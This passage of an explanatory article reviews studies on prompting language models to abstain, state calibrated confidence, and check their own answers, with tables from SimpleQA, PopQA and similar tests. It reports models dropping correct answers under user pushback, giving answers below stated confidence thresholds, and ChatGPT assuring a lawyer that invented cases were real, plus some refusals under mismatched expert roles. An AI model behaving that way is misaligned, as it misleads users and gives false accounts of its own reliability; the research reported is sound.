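Many users tell the model "Do not make things up" instead of giving it permission to say "I don't know." None of the experiments above tests that order by itself. Hintsanen told the models what to do when evidence was missing, and Omar's team tested a caution about medical cases.

Like "cite only real papers", an order not to invent details forbids an error without giving the model an alternative. To obey it, the model would also have to recognise that the date or name it was about to write was invented. Work by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that models have some information about whether a detail is invented but use it poorly. A model that has combined real details into a false reference may have no information indicating that the reference is false.

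The closest evidence comes from studies that asked chatbots for references. Naser's and Niimi's prompts included cautious instructions, but the chatbots still fabricated some references, and neither study tested prompts without those instructions. In the *Reward Hacking* experiment, which included such a comparison, explicit permission to abstain reduced fabrication.

Google Cloud warns that "do not guess" can make a model fail at simple logic. The warning also applies to a strict order not to "make things up", since that could rule out any conclusion the source text doesn't state outright, including an estimate or a list of possible causes that the user wants.

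Giving the model an alternative removes some of these problems, as in "Do not make up dates. If you are not sure of one, write 'date unknown' and continue." The model can then leave out one detail and still answer the rest. This could matter a lot for longer answers. *KGHaluBench* requested three facts per question, and among the more capable models' responses that passed its check on the subject, about 40% got exactly one fact wrong or left it out. Declining all of those questions would have removed two correct facts for every one that was wrong or missing.

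## Stating how sure the model must be

Telling a model it may say "I don't know" doesn't specify how unsure it must be before it abstains. Some prompts set that level with a number, either a confidence threshold ("answer only if you are at least 90% sure") or a points penalty for wrong answers. Both amount to the same instruction, because any penalty for errors implies a threshold.

### From a penalty to a threshold

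Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the chance of being wrong is 1 − p, and the average score for answering is:

p − L × (1 − p)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, answering scores above zero on average only when the chance of being right, p, is greater than L/(1 + L). If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain even though the answer is more likely right than wrong.

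| Points lost for a wrong answer | Threshold | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |
| 99 | 99% | −39.0 |

With no penalty, any guess is worth making. A threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t). Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that the sample instruction for a 75% threshold in the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues deducts 2 points for a mistake instead of 3. Copying that instruction sets the threshold at 67%.

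A prompt can also reward the model for abstaining instead of penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining 0.75, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that such a rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of being right. According to Moon, to benefit from the rule, the model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold.

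### The experiment with stated penalties

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each question by itself and then again with a scoring rule. For the 50% threshold, they told the model to abstain if its probability of being right was below 50%, and that an abstention would count as 50% correct. This is equivalent to losing one point per error. The table scores both sets of answers this way, as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers can be calculated from the other figures.

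| One point lost per error | Right, question only | Wrong, question only | Score, question only | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | about 28% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | about 44% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | about 47% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | about 30% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the rule raised all four models' scores. Grok 4 gained the most, 20 points per 100 questions. If that gain came entirely from abstaining, Grok 4 withheld about 20 more wrong answers than right ones. Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3 points but was still far ahead, because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

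When Kalai and colleagues raised the penalty to 3 points and then 9, and stated the matching thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models scored below zero. Replying "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero.

With a penalty of 9, a score below zero means that a model gave more than one wrong answer for every nine right ones. So although each model was told to answer only when it was at least 90% likely to be right, fewer than 90% of its answers were right. With a penalty of 3, fewer than 75% were.

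Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. Such scores could come from a model that rates its answers 95% likely to be right when they are 70% likely, or from one that estimates its chances well but doesn't apply the threshold. The scores don't show which problem a model has, and the remedies differ. Better estimates of its own accuracy would help an overconfident model, while a model that ignores the threshold needs a different prompt or software that makes the decision for it.

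The experiment used each model's default settings, and newer models have since replaced all four. It is also unclear which OpenAI model was tested, because the paper lists GPT-5 but a copy of the notes for the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, lists GPT-5.2. The authors, most of whom have worked at OpenAI, acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so the scores for prompts with only the question are closer to everyday use.

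### Telling a cautious model to guess

The same paper also gave GPT-5-mini and o4-mini the opposite instruction. Moon quotes the instruction, which begins "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure" and adds that an abstention will count as incorrect.

| SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini, question only | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, question only | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 20.2% |
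| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

One short instruction eliminated nearly all of GPT-5-mini's abstentions. The model gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, of which about 6 were right and 56 were wrong. About 9% of these extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it was free to abstain, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. The instruction made little difference to o4-mini, which had rarely abstained without it.

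Claude Opus 4.5 lost less by guessing. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% under the same instruction. It had previously abstained on about a third of the questions, so even if it then answered all of them, more than a quarter of the extra answers were right.

People often write "just give me your best guess" or "don't tell me you can't answer" to get a more direct reply. Kalai and colleagues didn't test those phrases, but a user who writes them is likewise asking the model to guess rather than abstain. Asking for a guess after the model has abstained is safer, because the user then knows that the answer is a guess. On questions as obscure as these, about nine in ten of GPT-5-mini's guesses would still be wrong.

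### Whether the model follows the number

If a model follows a stated confidence threshold, it should abstain more as the threshold rises. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (March 2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by turning 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt told the model to estimate its chance of being right, without writing it down, and to answer only if the estimate was above the threshold. Otherwise, the model was to reply "5", a request for advice from an all-knowing model. The threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

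GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, barely responded to the same prompt. It abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that.

The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so Gemma should abstain on every question at that threshold, but it abstained on more than 80% of questions with only 13 of the paraphrases. The version they chose for the main experiment made it abstain on every question. That version replaced "if you are more than T % confident" with "should your confidence be above" and made other small changes that kept the meaning. A user has no way of knowing in advance which wording will work.

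Although Gemma failed with the original prompt, it had an internal confidence signal that affected whether it abstained. When Kumaran and colleagues artificially strengthened or weakened this signal, Gemma's abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%. The original prompt apparently failed to make Gemma compare the signal with the threshold.

GPT-4o responded to the stated threshold but was too cautious. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model following the instruction should have answered every question. The offer of expert advice may have led GPT-4o to abstain more often than it would have with an ordinary "I don't know" option.

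Moon (November 2026) tested the wording from the *Nature* paper on 12 versions of four small open models. At a confidence threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised that to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point with that line, and lowered it slightly without it.

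The added line made the models far too cautious at the lower threshold of 50%. They answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. Software applied the same threshold to a corrected estimate of each answer's chance of being right. It answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. The software scored better under the stated rule, although the correction had used labelled answers from the same set of questions.

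Moon also tested whether the models simply lacked a good estimate of their chances of being correct. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct (70%, for example) and asked whether to give it or abstain. At 70%, the model should give the answer under a 50% threshold and withhold it under a 90% one. The small models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold still barely changed how often they abstained on real questions. The study did not test any leading commercial models.

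Stating a penalty for wrong answers has also done little to make commercial models abstain. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, that they would lose anywhere from a fraction of a point to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models' abstention rates hardly changed, even though a 100-point penalty implies a confidence threshold of 99%.

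The models also had to state their confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% when the penalty for a wrong answer was at least 10 points. With a penalty that large, answering is worthwhile only if confidence is at least 91%, so by its own figures the model should usually have abstained. Its decision to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling the models to base that decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

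GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions without any instruction, so the prompt may partly explain why it tended not to abstain here. Wang and colleagues told the models to "Provide your best answer", which resembles the instruction that reversed GPT-5-mini's tendency to abstain in the *Nature* paper.

### Penalties for errors and rewards for abstaining

How a prompt describes the stakes may explain some of these differences. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, took away 1 for a wrong one and gave 0.4 for abstaining, so answering would score better on average only if the model was more than 70% likely to be right. Whenever the model abstained, they asked for its best guess to count the right answers it had withheld.

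| Points stated in the prompt | Threshold implied | Error share among answers | Right answers it still gave | Wrong answers it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right +1, wrong −1, abstain +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 90% | 48% |
| Right +1, wrong −100, abstain +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 91% | 47% |
| Right +1, wrong −1, abstain +40 | No answer pays | 28.5% | 68% | 78% |

Raising the penalty for errors a hundredfold changed almost nothing. When the reward for abstaining was raised a hundredfold instead, the share of the model's answers that were wrong fell by about a third, but the model also withheld many more right answers. Abstaining then earned 40 points and answering earned at most 1, so the model should have abstained every time, but it still answered some questions.

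This suggests that a prompt should say abstaining is worthwhile instead of threatening the model with a penalty. The *Nature* paper's wording does that, which may be why the four leading models responded to it. But when Moon used the same wording, raising the threshold had almost no effect. Moon thinks that whether the prompt rewards abstaining at all may matter more than the size of the reward.

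Zong and colleagues also compared a plain "I don't know" instruction with their full prompt, which combined the points, a request for a confidence figure and five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." Their published rates give these approximate counts:

| GPT-5-mini, per 100 PopQA questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
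| Full prompt | 36 | 20 | 44 |

The plain instruction produced about 14 fewer right answers and about 14 fewer wrong ones than the full prompt. It is therefore better only when a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Moon found something similar in small models. At a 75% threshold, they abstained 10% to 35% of the time, depending on how the rule was worded, but 55% of the time when told "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'".

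For an ordinary user, the exact percentage is probably the least important part of the instruction. "If you are less than 90% sure, write 'not sure'" at least gives the model a phrase to use when it abstains, but the answers it does give may not be 90% reliable.

### Asking for a confidence figure

A user can ask for a percentage beside each claim, instead of putting a threshold in the prompt, and then decide which claims to trust. Wang and colleagues used software to discard answers whose stated confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 points or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score substantially, from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, but the model would have scored zero by abstaining every time.

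Asking the model for a confidence figure can also affect how often it answers. When Zong and colleagues removed this request from their full prompt, GPT-5-mini abstained too readily, answering only 25% of the questions instead of 56%.

The percentages are useful as probabilities only if they match accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims marked 80% are right. Whether they do depends heavily on the difficulty of the questions. Wang and colleagues compared Humanity's Last Exam with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that the models found much easier. The gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

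| Model | Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam | Gap | Confidence on GPQA Diamond | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 51 points | 94% | 6 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 57 points | 86% | 9 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 83 points | 92% | 26 points |

Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence was nearly the same on both sets, although its accuracy was far lower on the harder one. A stated confidence of 90% from this model could therefore be roughly right on one subject and far too high on another.

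Models also differ. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. They squared the difference between the probability a model stated and the result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so an answer marked 90% scored 0.01 if it was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. Lower averages are better, and guessing at random while always stating 25% would average 0.1875.

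Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103 each. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating their confidence honestly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. This kind of score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure the quality of the confidence figures alone.

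Stated confidence is especially unreliable in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong.

Newer and larger models can also be confidently wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the part of the test where the relevant evidence was buried, 167 wrong answers came with a confidence figure, and 120 of those figures (72%) were above 80%. Checking only the answers marked below 80% would therefore have missed most of these errors. The 72% is not the error rate among high-confidence answers, since most right answers may have had high figures too.

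On easier questions, a model's stated confidence can at least help to rank its answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 general-knowledge questions. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one from the same model, the right answer had the higher confidence about 94% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 96% for DeepSeek. Both models got more than 90% of the questions right, so these results depend on only eight or nine wrong answers per model.

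The confidence figures also changed with the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers the same but asked for the confidence in different words, for example by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, the confidence crossed an 80% threshold.

They also tested confidence figures beside each claim in a longer answer, which is closer to what users are likely to want. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence figure for each. Wikipedia articles supported 83 of the claims, contradicted five and didn't settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. These averages are rough because only five claims were contradicted, but a reader would probably not take 83% as a warning, and one of the five had a figure of at least 90%.

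A model can still make false claims when its confidence figures match its accuracy perfectly. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every answer wrong, give each one 0% confidence and have no calibration error. A user who asks for percentages can check the claims with the lowest ones first, but any claim that matters needs checking, even if the model gives it 95%.

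## Asking the model to check its answer

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model to judge it, with a question such as "Are you sure?" or "Is this case real?" The user can also ask the original question again in a new chat and compare the two answers.

When a model checks its own answer, that answer is part of the text it responds to, so the model may repeat any mistakes it made. For this reason, Chain-of-Verification hides the draft while the model answers fact-checking questions about it. A user who expresses doubt can also lead the model to drop a correct answer.

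### "Are you sure?"

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 maths and reasoning questions. They replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate copy of the conversation, with "You are wrong!" Neither reply contained new information about the question.

| Right answers out of 200 | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
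| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 right answers and corrected only six wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected ten wrong answers and abandoned nine right ones, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. When then told "You are wrong!", it abandoned 93 right answers. The same prompt can barely affect one model's overall accuracy and greatly reduce another's, and a user can't tell in advance which will happen.

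The scoring may exaggerate the damage. Saadat and Nemzer marked the second reply to each question as either correct or incorrect, so a reply that only expressed doubt presumably counted as incorrect. Their questions also required reasoning rather than recall of names and dates.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested how small open models respond to pushback on general-knowledge questions. Qwen2.5-7B got 119 of 200 questions right at first. After "I think that's wrong", it lost 71 of those right answers and corrected 12 wrong ones, which left it with 60. When asked more mildly to answer again, and to change its answer only if sure it was wrong, it lost five right answers and corrected none.

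Tran also tried suggesting an answer without saying the model was wrong. Suggesting the right answer corrected 57 wrong ones, but after a plausible wrong suggestion, the model dropped 77 right ones. If a user asks "Wasn't it 1931?" and the model agrees, it may only be repeating the user's guess.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found much the same imbalance in a Qwen model and a Llama model. Under pushback, Qwen abandoned 41.8% of its right answers and corrected 12.5% of its wrong ones, while Llama abandoned 43.1% and corrected 14.0%. At those rates, challenging every answer raises accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the answers were right to begin with. The most damaging kind of pushback differed between the models. Qwen gave way more often to "Are you sure?" than to an emotional appeal, and Llama did the reverse.

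Some users paste one chatbot's criticism into another chatbot. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with multiple-choice questions. They had models write arguments for wrong options, then showed each argument to a model that had just answered correctly. With reasoning modes switched off, the seven models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their right answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, or 30.4% when told it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. On average, one sentence of argument changed nearly as many answers as ten. Every argument was for a wrong answer, so the study doesn't measure how often a sound objection corrects a mistake.

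If a model changes its answer when challenged, that is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong, and keeping the answer is not strong evidence that it was right. GPT-5.2 got 67 questions wrong at first, and still had the wrong answer to 61 of them after being asked "Are you sure?"

### "Is this reference real?"

In *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues asked the 13 models from their benchmark to judge 100 references, half valid and half invalid, one per prompt. The models judged 38% of them correctly on average. Only Baidu's ERNIE scored above 50%. It reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

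Guessing by coin toss would score about 50%, and so would calling every reference real. Bad luck is unlikely to explain a score this low, because coin tosses would score 38 or lower on only about one such test in a hundred.

On average, the models accepted 30% of the valid references and rejected 46% of the invalid ones. If every response contained a clear verdict, they accepted the other 54%, which would make them more likely to accept an invalid reference than a valid one. A model that only lacked knowledge would accept both kinds equally often, so either the references misled the models or something went wrong in the scoring.

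The 50 valid and 50 invalid references in the test came from Xu and colleagues' audit of published papers. In that audit, people checked 2,530 references that software had flagged because it found no close match for the title. They confirmed 739 as invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with wrong details. Another 1,301 were valid. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 100 references for the test, and the choice could greatly affect the results.

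The valid references may have been unusually hard to recognise. They could have come from the 1,301 that the software had already failed to match. If they came instead from the references that the software had passed, it had compared only their titles, whereas the prompt asked whether the title, authors, year and venue were all accurate. A model that correctly rejected a reference for a wrong year would then have lost a point.

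Errors repeated across many papers may explain why the models accepted some of the invalid references, but probably not all. One reference in the audit gives a real paper, *AugMix*, a slightly wrong title. That wrong title appears in 16 of the audited papers, and Google Scholar lists 220 citations of it, so a model trained on those papers could easily accept it. But if the 50 invalid references had the same mix as the audit, only about nine were real works with wrong details, and the models accepted about 27.

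The models had to reply in a strict computer-readable format, which could also have lowered their scores. Xu and colleagues don't report how they scored replies that software could not read. If they counted those replies as wrong, scores would be lower on both valid and invalid references.

The 38% is therefore poor evidence that models do worse than chance at recognising references invented by chatbots, and few of the invalid references may have been invented by chatbots. But it also gives no reason to trust a model's verdict. A user who deleted every reference that these models did not accept would have lost 70% of the valid ones. ChatGPT made the opposite error in *Mata v. Avianca*, when it told a lawyer that cases it had invented were real.

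### Asking who wrote it

A model can easily give the same wrong answer several times if the only choices are yes and no. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests an indirect question, which is who wrote the paper. In one example, a model said that a paper called "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, but it named the authors as Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. A model that had learned about a real paper should name the same people each time.

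Agrawal and colleagues compare this to the advice that detectives should interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. "What was the suspect holding?" is a better test of whether two witnesses agree than "Was the suspect holding a gun?"

In one study, researchers had each model produce 1,000 titles on computer-science topics, then searched the web for each exact title to see which were real. They asked the model ten times whether each paper existed and three times, in separate sessions, who wrote it. The models often gave inconsistent authors for invented papers and often recalled the authors of real ones. This suggests that a model can contain information about which of its references are invented, even though it presents them all with the same confidence.

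The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. More recently, Topaz and colleagues found that models often give a real paper the right first author and then invent the co-authors. If two author lists agree only on the first author, the paper may therefore still be real, and a user who required a full match would reject it.

### Why real facts recur

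A chatbot normally picks each word partly at random, using probabilities the model computes. Asking the same question in a new chat repeats this random process. If the model learned a fact well in training, most of the probability is on one answer, and repeated attempts tend to agree. If the model is inventing an answer, the probability may be spread over many candidates, so the attempts may differ.

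Suppose a model, asked for someone's birthday, gives one date 90% of the time. Two fresh attempts will both give that date 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If the model instead picks any of 365 dates with equal probability, two attempts will agree once in 365 tries on average. Real models rarely spread their answers so evenly. A model that gives the same wrong date 60% of the time will give it in both attempts 36% of the time.

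This works only if the model can't see its first answer, so the second attempt needs a new chat with no memory of the first.

Xu and colleagues ran the same requests repeatedly and found that valid references recurred more often than invalid ones. They scored recurrence from 0 if every title was different to nearly 1 if the same few kept coming back. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for its valid references and 0.04 for its invalid ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.57 and 0.18. The papers that recurred most were famous, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a method for analysing medical images. A real but obscure paper may come up only once, so a reference that doesn't recur isn't necessarily fake.

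### Keeping only the references that recur

To measure how well repetition works as a filter, Naser asked each of ten models for references three times with the same prompt. Each title could then be counted by how often it recurred within one model and how many models gave it.

| Where the title appeared | Share verified |
|---|---|
| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |
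| One of three attempts by the same model | 28.6% |
| Two or three of three attempts by the same model | 88.9% |

Requiring two models to agree, instead of relying on one, raises the verified share by about 71 percentage points, and requiring three or more adds only another eight. Repeating the prompt in one chatbot works about as well as asking two different ones (88.9% verified against 87.4%) and needs only one account.

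The figures probably make the filters look better than they are. In one of Naser's tasks, the models chose five papers from a list in the prompt, and every model received the same lists. If two models copied the same title, it would count as agreement and would presumably pass verification, although neither had recalled anything. Naser doesn't say whether the filter figures exclude that task.

The low figures for single appearances probably understate how many of those papers were real, because Naser's strict match rejected many real papers for small errors. A slightly misremembered title would probably fail verification and also fail to match the title another model gave, so a real paper would be counted as an unverified reference that appeared only once. The gap between 16.5% and 95.6% therefore partly reflects how exactly the models recalled references.

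Filtering out titles that don't recur also discards real papers. More than a quarter of the titles that appeared in only one of three attempts were verified as real. Naser doesn't report how many real papers each filter removes. It seems better to use recurrence to decide which references to look up first than to delete the others without checking them.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the models are related. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had 54% of their combined titles in common, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs of models. Two models from one company may have learned from much the same text, so they can share its gaps and mistakes. Naser tested only small and mid-sized models, without web search, and left out those built specially for reasoning.

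### Abstaining when two answers disagree

Kalai and colleagues used repeated answers to decide when a model should abstain. In their two-sample test, a model answers the same question twice, independently. In a further prompt, the same model sees both answers and says whether they are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer, and if not, the user gets "I don't know". The model only has to judge whether the two answers match, which is much easier than judging whether one of them is true.

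The test was run in February 2026 on SimpleQA, with the same four models as the experiment on stated penalties. In both, the error rate is the accuracy minus the score when each error loses one point. For Gemini 3 Pro with the two-sample test, that is 0.61 − 0.52, or about 9%.

| SimpleQA, no scoring rule in the prompt | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single answer | 71% | 49% | 49% | 37% |
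| Accuracy, two-sample test | 61% | 42% | 36% | 34% |
| Error rate, single answer | about 28% | about 44% | about 47% | about 30% |
| Error rate, two-sample test | about 9% | about 14% | about 15% | about 20% |
| Error share among answers, single answer | about 28% | about 47% | about 49% | about 45% |
| Error share among answers, two-sample test | about 13% | about 25% | about 29% | about 37% |

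When asked to check their answers, all four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 withheld about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones. This is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a right one. Gemini 3 Pro withheld 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so the harm would have to be more than about half the benefit.

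The error share also fell for every model, so the models were not just abstaining at random. The test removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but only 14% of the right answers from Gemini and GPT-5, and 27% of those from Grok.

The two-sample test also compares well with stating a penalty in the prompt. When each error lost one point, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.52 with the test alone and 0.46 with the stated penalty alone, while GPT-5 scored 0.28 and 0.18. The two methods scored about the same for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models scored highest with both methods combined, though Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 0.17.

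Comparing two answers was much less helpful for finding the right one. When Kalai and colleagues also told the models never to abstain and had each model choose the better of its two answers, accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points. If two answers conflict, a user should therefore treat the question as open instead of asking the chatbot to choose between them.

For a short question, the user can easily compare two dates or names by hand, without a third prompt. Long answers take more work to compare because two versions may differ on only one claim. Newer models have replaced all four in the experiment, so the size of the benefit may have changed, but the method does not depend on a particular model.

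### Errors that survive repetition

The two-sample test missed about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. In most of these cases, the model presumably made the same mistake twice. Claude had already abstained on about a third of the questions when asked only once, which may have removed many of the shaky answers the test would otherwise have caught.

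Tran examined 81 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B that stayed wrong after one request to answer again. Further requests in the same chat, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them, and asking in a new chat corrected none. The new-chat result is unsurprising because the software was set to always pick the most probable word, so the same question should produce the same answer. Consumer chatbots usually vary more, so the *Nature* results are a better guide to how often errors recur in practice.

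Asking several chatbots doesn't solve the problem if they learned the same mistake. A wrong title for *AugMix* appears in at least 16 published papers, and models trained on those papers could all repeat it. Models trained before a fact changed can also all give the outdated version, in every new chat.

Agreement between attempts also can't establish that a source supports a claim. A model may cite a famous paper in every attempt because it is famous, even if the paper contains nothing about the claim.

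Repeating a question is therefore most useful for finding answers to distrust. If the chatbot gives two different dates for the same event, the user knows that at least one is wrong without checking another source. Matching dates can also be wrong, so the user still has to look up any that matter.

Tran's experiments also illustrate how looking something up can help. When the prompt included a reference-text sentence containing the right answer, four models corrected 67% to 76% of their stubborn errors. When the sentence was on the subject but didn't contain the answer, they corrected at most 12% by the study's main scoring method. However, a user who has found a sentence containing the answer no longer needs the chatbot to confirm it.

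## Expert roles, threats and orders to be brief

Many users open a prompt with "You are a world-class physicist", end it with a threat or the offer of a tip, or tell the model to keep its answer short. None of these gives the model a fact it lacks or tells it when not to answer, but they can change the answer in other ways. A model told "You are a cardiologist" is more likely to write with a specialist's vocabulary and level of detail, whether or not the details are right. An order to be brief leaves less room for doubts and corrections.

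Expert roles are popular partly because AI companies recommend them. According to *Playing Pretend* by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), Google has advised users to assign a role, and OpenAI has suggested the prompt "You are a world-class Python developer." Users hope that a model imitating an expert will be right as often as an expert.

### Expert roles on exam questions

Basil and colleagues belong to the Wharton group that also tested "think step by step". They gave six models 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered every question 25 times per prompt. Some prompts told the model to act as a world-class expert in a named field, while others told it to act as a layperson, a young child or a toddler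 "who thinks the moon is made of cheese."

On the science questions, no expert role reliably improved any model's accuracy. The only significant gain came from the young-child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points. The study made dozens of comparisons, so that gain could be due to chance. All three low-knowledge roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler role lowered GPT-4o's.

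On MMLU-Pro, expert roles gave five of the six models no significant gain, and the study found nine significant losses. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved with all five expert roles, including by 8.9 points with the engineering expert. The study used each role on all 300 questions, so the engineering expert also answered questions about law. If the engineering role worked by bringing out knowledge of engineering, it is hard to see why the other four roles helped too.

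Matching the expert role to the question didn't help either. A model told to act as a physics expert did not answer the physics questions significantly better than one with no role. A mismatched role could do harm by making the model refuse to answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had a role from an unrelated field, it declined an average of 10.56 of its 25 attempts at each question, usually saying it lacked the expertise. The published summary gives no error rates, so it's unclear how many wrong answers the refusals prevented.

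Every prompt in the comparison, including the one without a role, came with the instruction "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The study therefore measured the effect of adding a specific role to a vague one.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that fairly small open models became less accurate when given an expert role. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In a separate written test, one model correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to be a maths expert. Roles did improve the format and tone of some written answers, such as a professional email. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role makes the model focus on following instructions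 at the expense of recalling facts, but they did not test this directly.

Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication, that roles are still "immensely useful" for changing the kind of response a user gets. Meincke said the role shouldn't matter for established facts such as the capital of the UK.

### Expert roles in written answers

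These multiple-choice tests, like the Wharton tests of "think step by step", can't show whether a role makes a model invent facts in a written answer.

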